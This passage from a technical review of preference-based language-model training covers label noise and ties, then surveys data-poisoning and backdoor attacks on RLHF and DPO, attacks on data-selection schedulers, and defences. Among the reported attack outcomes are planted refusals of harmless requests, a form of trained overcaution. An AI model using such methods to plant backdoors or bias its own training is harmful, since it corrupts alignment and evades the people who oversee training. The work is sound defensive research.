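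They also measured how well the method finds the reversed labels, which none of the selection studies did. With 20 percent of the labels reversed, the average weight on the "reversed" case was 0.47 for those pairs and 0.20 for the rest. There are four times as many untouched pairs, so they received about 62 percent of the total "reversed" weight. Some of their original labels were surely wrong, but the method must also be working against many correct ones. It still helps overall because it corrects the reversed pairs more strongly.

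The model's own margin is the only evidence about whether a label is correct, so an early mistake can reinforce itself. Without the warm-up and the confidence check, the average win rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model dropped from 59.0 to 48.9 percent. Extending the warm-up from 7 to 30 percent of the run improved results on data with 20 percent reversed labels. A warm-up of several epochs would probably make results worse, because the model could memorise wrong labels, and their margins would look just like those of correct ones.

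### The separate class for ties

Removing the tie case lowered the average win rate in the same test only from 59.0 to 57.6 percent, while removing the reversed case lowered it to 51.6 percent. On MultiPref, the average tie weight increased in the expected order, but only slightly, from 0.081 for unanimous pairs to 0.090 for divided pairs and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie.

The standardised margin may be part of the reason. In the pool of 1,000, the average margin is 1.2 and the standard deviation is about 1.3, so an ambiguous pair with a margin of zero has a z of −0.9, which the method treats as evidence for a reversed label. If the three cases start with equal weight and all scaling factors are 1, the method gives this pair a weight of 0.75 for "reversed" and only 0.12 for "tie".

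Tests with artificial ties show the same tendency. Cho and colleagues replaced 30 percent of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, then examined them with a model trained on the original data. The weight on "reversed" was 0.067 higher for these pairs than for other pairs, while the weight on "tie" was only 0.010 higher. Most of the weight still went to the recorded label.

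Nevertheless, the complete method handled ties well in training. Its win rate against ordinary DPO on the same data rose from 58.3 percent without added ties to 68.5 percent when ties made up 30 percent of the pairs. RE-PO reached 51.6 percent. When a pair has no right answer, pushes towards and against the recorded label partly cancel, so the method can weaken the effect of a misleading label without recognising the pair as a tie.

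### When disagreement is information

Treating every divided pair as noise discards some real preferences. *Diverging Preferences* argues that much disagreement reflects real differences in what people want, which standard reward models are not built to represent. For example, half the annotators may want a short answer and half a detailed one, without either group making a mistake.

Suppose two groups of equal size judge the same pair. One prefers response A with a reward difference of 2, and the other prefers B equally strongly. If we know a person's group, we can predict their choice with 88 percent accuracy, but the pooled labels are split evenly. The lowest possible average loss is 0.69 for a model that isn't given the judge's group and 0.37 for one that is. Almost half of the loss that looks irreducible therefore comes from missing information about the judge.

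A tie class would set the two rewards equal, which suits responses that everyone finds equally good but not a choice on which both groups feel strongly. Dropping the pair would hide the conflict. A developer could instead record who gave each label, train the model to take the user's wishes into account, or train it to ask what the user wants. With this extra information, the model could benefit from more training on such pairs. Without it, their loss would stay high, and the scheduler would select them even though the model was not learning from them.

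## Poisoned data and attacks on the scheduler

Honest labelling errors often have little in common, but an attacker can give every planted preference pair the same pattern, which a model can learn. The best-studied case is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word. If enough pairs mark the harmful response as better whenever the trigger is present, the model learns this rule and applies it to new prompts.

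The model's uncertainty about planted data of this kind is reducible, unlike its uncertainty about noise, so the model makes real learning progress on planted pairs, including held-out ones. A scheduler that measured learning progress perfectly would therefore select the planted pairs, even though it would ignore a television showing static.

In experiments on images, models learned such patterns quickly. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues planted nine kinds of backdoor, one at a time, in 10 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images. In all nine cases, the loss fell much faster on planted images than on clean ones, and in six the loss on planted images was almost zero after two epochs. The loss fell faster for backdoors that worked more reliably. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found the same in most cases, with exceptions for a simple attack called BadNets.

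### Random poison and learnable poison

An attacker can waste training with random data that always looks learnable, or plant a pattern that the scheduler selects because the model is learning it quickly. The table shows which signals are exposed to each attack by comparing their scores before and after a model learns the planted pattern. In this hypothetical example, the half-trained model has a margin of 1 on clear pairs, 0 on pairs with random labels and −1 on planted pairs, whose labels contradict what it has learned so far. After more training, the margins are 2, 0 and 2.

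| Signal | Clear pair, before | Random label, always | Planted pair, before | Planted pair, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 0.13 |
| Learnability score | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Learning progress | 0.19 | 0 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Reducible loss, reference from the same source | 0.19 | 0 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Reducible loss, clean reference | 0.19 | 0 | −0.81 | −2.00 |

Loss is vulnerable to both random labels and planted pairs, and the learnability score mainly to random labels. Learning progress is unaffected by random labels, but it is more than six times as high for a planted pair as for a clear one. If planted pairs make up 1 percent of an otherwise clear pool, a scheduler that samples in proportion to progress gives them about 6 percent of its draws. Their score falls to zero once the model has learned the pattern, but by then the backdoor is in place. If later safety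 training weakens the backdoor, the loss on planted pairs rises again, and a scheduler that follows absolute learning progress will sample them again.

Reducible loss is just as vulnerable if its reference model is trained on data from the same poisoned source, because the reference learns the planted pattern just as it would learn annotators' consistent errors. A reference trained on clean data still prefers the better response (a margin of −2 on planted pairs), so planted pairs get the lowest score. This conclusion is based on the algebra and on how quickly models learn backdoors, not on a direct test of reducible loss on poisoned data.

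### How little poison is enough

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, planted a backdoor in random pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which has about 42,500 pairs. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on clean data preferred the safer response 73 percent of the time. On prompts with the trigger, this fell to 42.5 percent when 0.5 percent of the pairs (212) were poisoned, and to 28 percent when 5 percent were poisoned. Accuracy without the trigger did not fall, so ordinary testing would not reveal the backdoor.

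The backdoor did not pass easily from the reward model to the language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The backdoor generally reached the language model only when about 5 percent of the pairs were poisoned. Poisoning 3 percent was enough only if the reinforcement learning lasted two epochs instead of one, or if the planted pairs all concerned one topic. A scheduler that over-sampled planted pairs by a factor of 1.7 would raise their share from 3 to 5 percent, which might be enough for the backdoor to reach the language model.

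DPO, which has no separate reward model, proved easier to poison. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) compared poisoning random pairs with poisoning pairs chosen for their influence on training. GPT-4 used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate the harmfulness of Llama 2's responses to prompts containing the trigger. The table shows the average ratings after five epochs.

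| Share of pairs poisoned | Random pairs | Chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

By this measure, poisoning a chosen 0.5 percent of the pairs did as much harm as poisoning a random 4 percent. A clean reward model showed a looser match, scoring the harm at 2.46 for the chosen pairs and 3.02 for the random ones. GPT-4's rating for the chosen pairs rose from 2.09 after two epochs to 3.42 after five, which suggests that a scheduler could strengthen a backdoor just by returning to the same few pairs.

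Attacks without a trigger needed far more data. Poisoning a chosen 25 percent of pairs had about the same effect as poisoning a random 50 percent, probably because clean pairs contradict poisoned ones when no trigger separates them. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma, so an attacker who didn't know the model would lose much of the advantage of choosing which pairs to poison.

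Choosing pairs helped less in Rando and Tramèr's experiments. They concluded that poisoning the most harmful conversations was about as effective as random poisoning, although the results varied with the share of data poisoned. When 0.5 percent was poisoned, the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts was 49 percent with chosen pairs and 42.5 percent with random ones. When 3 percent was poisoned, it was 29 percent with chosen pairs and 38 percent with random ones.

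In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety-related pairs and found that, even without a trigger, the effect of reversing labels depended heavily on which labels were reversed. A 1-billion-parameter model scored 92.3 on a safety benchmark after training on clean data, and 92.8 with 5 percent of the labels reversed at random. Reversing the 5 percent most strongly tied to safety, judging by the model's internal features, lowered the score to 71.8. That model scored 91.3 on ordinary chat, slightly above the clean model's 89.4.

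*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) helps explain why reversing some preference labels matters more than reversing others. It proves that, in a simplified form of DPO, reversing a label changes the pair's gradient by an amount that depends only on how the two responses differ, not on what the model has learned. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability of p, training pushes the model towards that response with strength 1 − p. After the reversal, training pushes it away with strength p, so the total change in strength is always 1. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) adds that a smaller set of reversals can sometimes produce the same reward function as a larger one.

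*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the smallest share of poisoned data in a successful attack. Reversing 0.3 percent of the labels succeeded almost completely in a safety alignment test with a 7-billion-parameter model. In other domains, such as simulated robots and recommendations, comparable success often required reversing 1 to 10 percent.

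Models also differ widely in how vulnerable they are. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned 3 percent of a preference data set so that a trigger would make models mention a particular company or political subject. Across 22 models, the trigger raised the average frequency of these mentions by 0.7 to 82 percentage points. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

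The number of poisoned examples may be a better measure of risk than their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested backdoors in the fine-tuning of GPT-3.5-Turbo and found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, while the amount of clean data made little difference. Rando and Tramèr, by contrast, thought the share mattered more in RLHF.

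Concentrating poisoned examples can weaken their effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples which fail to create a backdoor on their own can create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task. From the clean examples, the model learns to associate the bad behaviour with the trigger rather than the task. A scheduler therefore doesn't always strengthen a backdoor by over-sampling poisoned examples, or make the model safer by diluting them.

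### Attacks on the selection rule

In these studies, the planted data went straight into training. When a scheduler chooses the training data, an attacker also needs it to select the planted examples. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, tested this on active learning with images, where the learner requested labels for 10 percent of a pool over ten rounds. Planted images, altered to make the model uncertain, made up 0.5 percent of the pool. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10.

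| Selection rule | Planted images selected | Success rate of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Smallest margin between the top two classes | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Highest entropy | 89.4% | 43.7% |
| Lowest confidence | 95.8% | 48.2% |

Under the entropy rule, planted images made up about 4.5 percent of the selected data, nine times their share of the pool. The backdoor worked almost three times as often as under random selection, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed. But selecting planted images did not always make an attack succeed, since a different kind of trigger worked only about 10 percent of the time even when the learner trained on every planted image from the start.

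The attackers had full access to the model. When they designed the images using a different model, the scheduler selected them no more often than random selection would, because the two models were uncertain about different images. The scheduler also picked most of the planted images in the first round, before further training had changed the model.

*Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studied how examples are chosen for supervised training of language models. About a tenth of the pool came from a malicious supplier, and each selector kept the top-scoring 15 percent. The over-sampling factor is the share of planted records in the selected data divided by their share of the pool. With this budget, it reaches its maximum of 1/0.15, or 6.67, when the selector keeps every planted record.

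| Planted content | Selector | Over-sampling factor | Change in the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless requests | IFD (difficulty) | 6.07 | Refusals rose from 0% to 94% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | DEITA (quality) | 0.93 | Refusals rose from 0% to 1% |
| False facts | DEITA (quality) | 3.64 | Truthfulness score fell by 7.2 points |
| False facts | AlpaGasus (quality) | 0.20 | Truthfulness score fell by 0.3 points |
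| Insecure code | DEITA (quality) | 6.67 | Insecure programs rose from 0% to 57% |

The factor was only 1.21 before the supplier adapted the refusals to the IFD selector. No selector was safe against every attack. IFD kept none of the insecure code, but DEITA kept all of it. Using a larger model to score the records increased the risk. In a test that kept only the top 5 percent, the factor for false facts rose from 2.84 to 7.04 as the scoring model grew from 8 to 32 billion parameters.

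Over-sampling clearly increased unwarranted refusals. A model trained on records chosen by another selector, LESS, refused 19 percent of harmless requests, compared with 1 percent when Ren and colleagues drew the same number of records at random from the same pool. The result for false facts was weaker, because the selector had no more effect than a similar random control.

An attacker who controls the scheduler may not need bad data. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) found that changing only the order of the training batches can harm a model. Random batches move the model in the right direction on average, but a deliberately chosen sequence may not. The attack worked about as well without access to the model as with it.

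### Learning progress as a target

No published study seems to have tested an attack on a learning-progress scheduler with preference data, so the claim that these schedulers are vulnerable is an inference. Attackers can make other selection rules over-select planted data, models learn backdoors quickly, and poisoning a few percent of preference pairs or less can be enough for an attack to succeed. An attacker might not need to tailor the data to the scheduler, because an effective backdoor tends to produce fast learning progress anyway.

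Attackers may need less access to the model here than in active learning. Zhi and colleagues' attack failed on unfamiliar models because uncertainty about a particular image varies from model to model, but a simple trigger should be easy for most models to learn. Ren and colleagues' planted facts still had a factor of 7.07 when the attackers designed them with an 8-billion-parameter model and the target model had 32 billion parameters.

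The danger also depends on what the scheduler scores. In the earlier example, a source with 1 percent planted pairs has an average progress of 0.196, compared with 0.186 for a clean source, so a scheduler that chooses between whole sources would hardly react. A scheduler that scores single pairs or treats the attacker's data as a separate source would react strongly.

### Defences

Ren and colleagues tested a defence that checks whether the selector keeps more of any one supplier's records than chance would explain. If a supplier provides 500 of 5,000 records and the selector keeps 750 in total, chance would select about 75 of that supplier's records. A much higher number triggers a review, although this can also happen to an honest supplier of excellent data. The check is less effective when the attacker spreads the data over several suppliers. With six suppliers, it detected 48 percent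 of attacks with false facts and 34 percent of those with insecure code. A fixed cap on each supplier's share, which the study did not test, would probably have the same weakness.

The other part of their defence requires two dissimilar selectors to agree. It ranks each record by the worse of its two positions, so a record that one selector puts in the top 1 percent and the other in the bottom half is unlikely to be selected. This lowered the over-sampling factor from 3.59 to 0.67 for false facts and from 6.67 to 0 for insecure code. The damage to truthfulness shrank by 75 percent, and the insecure programs disappeared. The defence kept 96 percent of the valuable clean records in the false-facts case and 90 percent in the insecure-code case, compared with 51 and 60 percent for the safer selector alone.

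The combined rule also held up when the attackers knew it and picked their best records accordingly. The factor was 0.56 for false facts and still zero for insecure code. Ren and colleagues did not test attackers who write new records for the combined rule. A learning-progress scheduler could likewise require a second, unrelated score before it selects a pair.

A trusted reference set would help more directly, because training on planted pairs should bring no progress on clean ones. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) tested ways of extracting such a set from poisoned image data. Its method, Meta-Sift, picked 1,000 examples, none of them poisoned, in every setting of the main comparison. Preference labels are harder to verify than image labels because unusual opinions can be sincere.

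Li, Koren and colleagues treat fast learning as a sign that an example may be poisoned. Their method sets aside the 1 percent of examples with the lowest loss early in training, then trains the model to unlearn them. Backdoors then succeeded about as rarely as random guessing would, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. Deleting low-loss examples did not work, because some poisoned examples had a high loss and a few of the attacks needed only 50 or 100 examples. A scheduler could likewise inspect any pair that shows unusually fast progress before practising it further, though it would also flag easy clean data.

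Relabelling heavily selected pairs is another plausible defence, but none of these studies tested it. In the example where planted pairs make up 1 percent of the pool and 6 percent of the draws, relabelling drawn pairs would find six times as many planted pairs per label as relabelling random pairs from the pool. A new annotator would usually correct a pair that marks a harmful response as better. Relabelling would not have stopped Zhi and colleagues' attack, because their planted images already had correct labels. It could also miss some *PoisonBench* pairs, because the response that mentions a company may be the better one.

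Defences that work on the labels alone have a mixed record. In Wu and colleagues' safety test, the attack still succeeded almost completely after they applied several existing defences. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes removing or down-weighting the pairs whose reversal would change training most. It proves bounds on the remaining error for any fixed set of reversals up to a chosen size. However, training also loses some of the most informative unaltered pairs.
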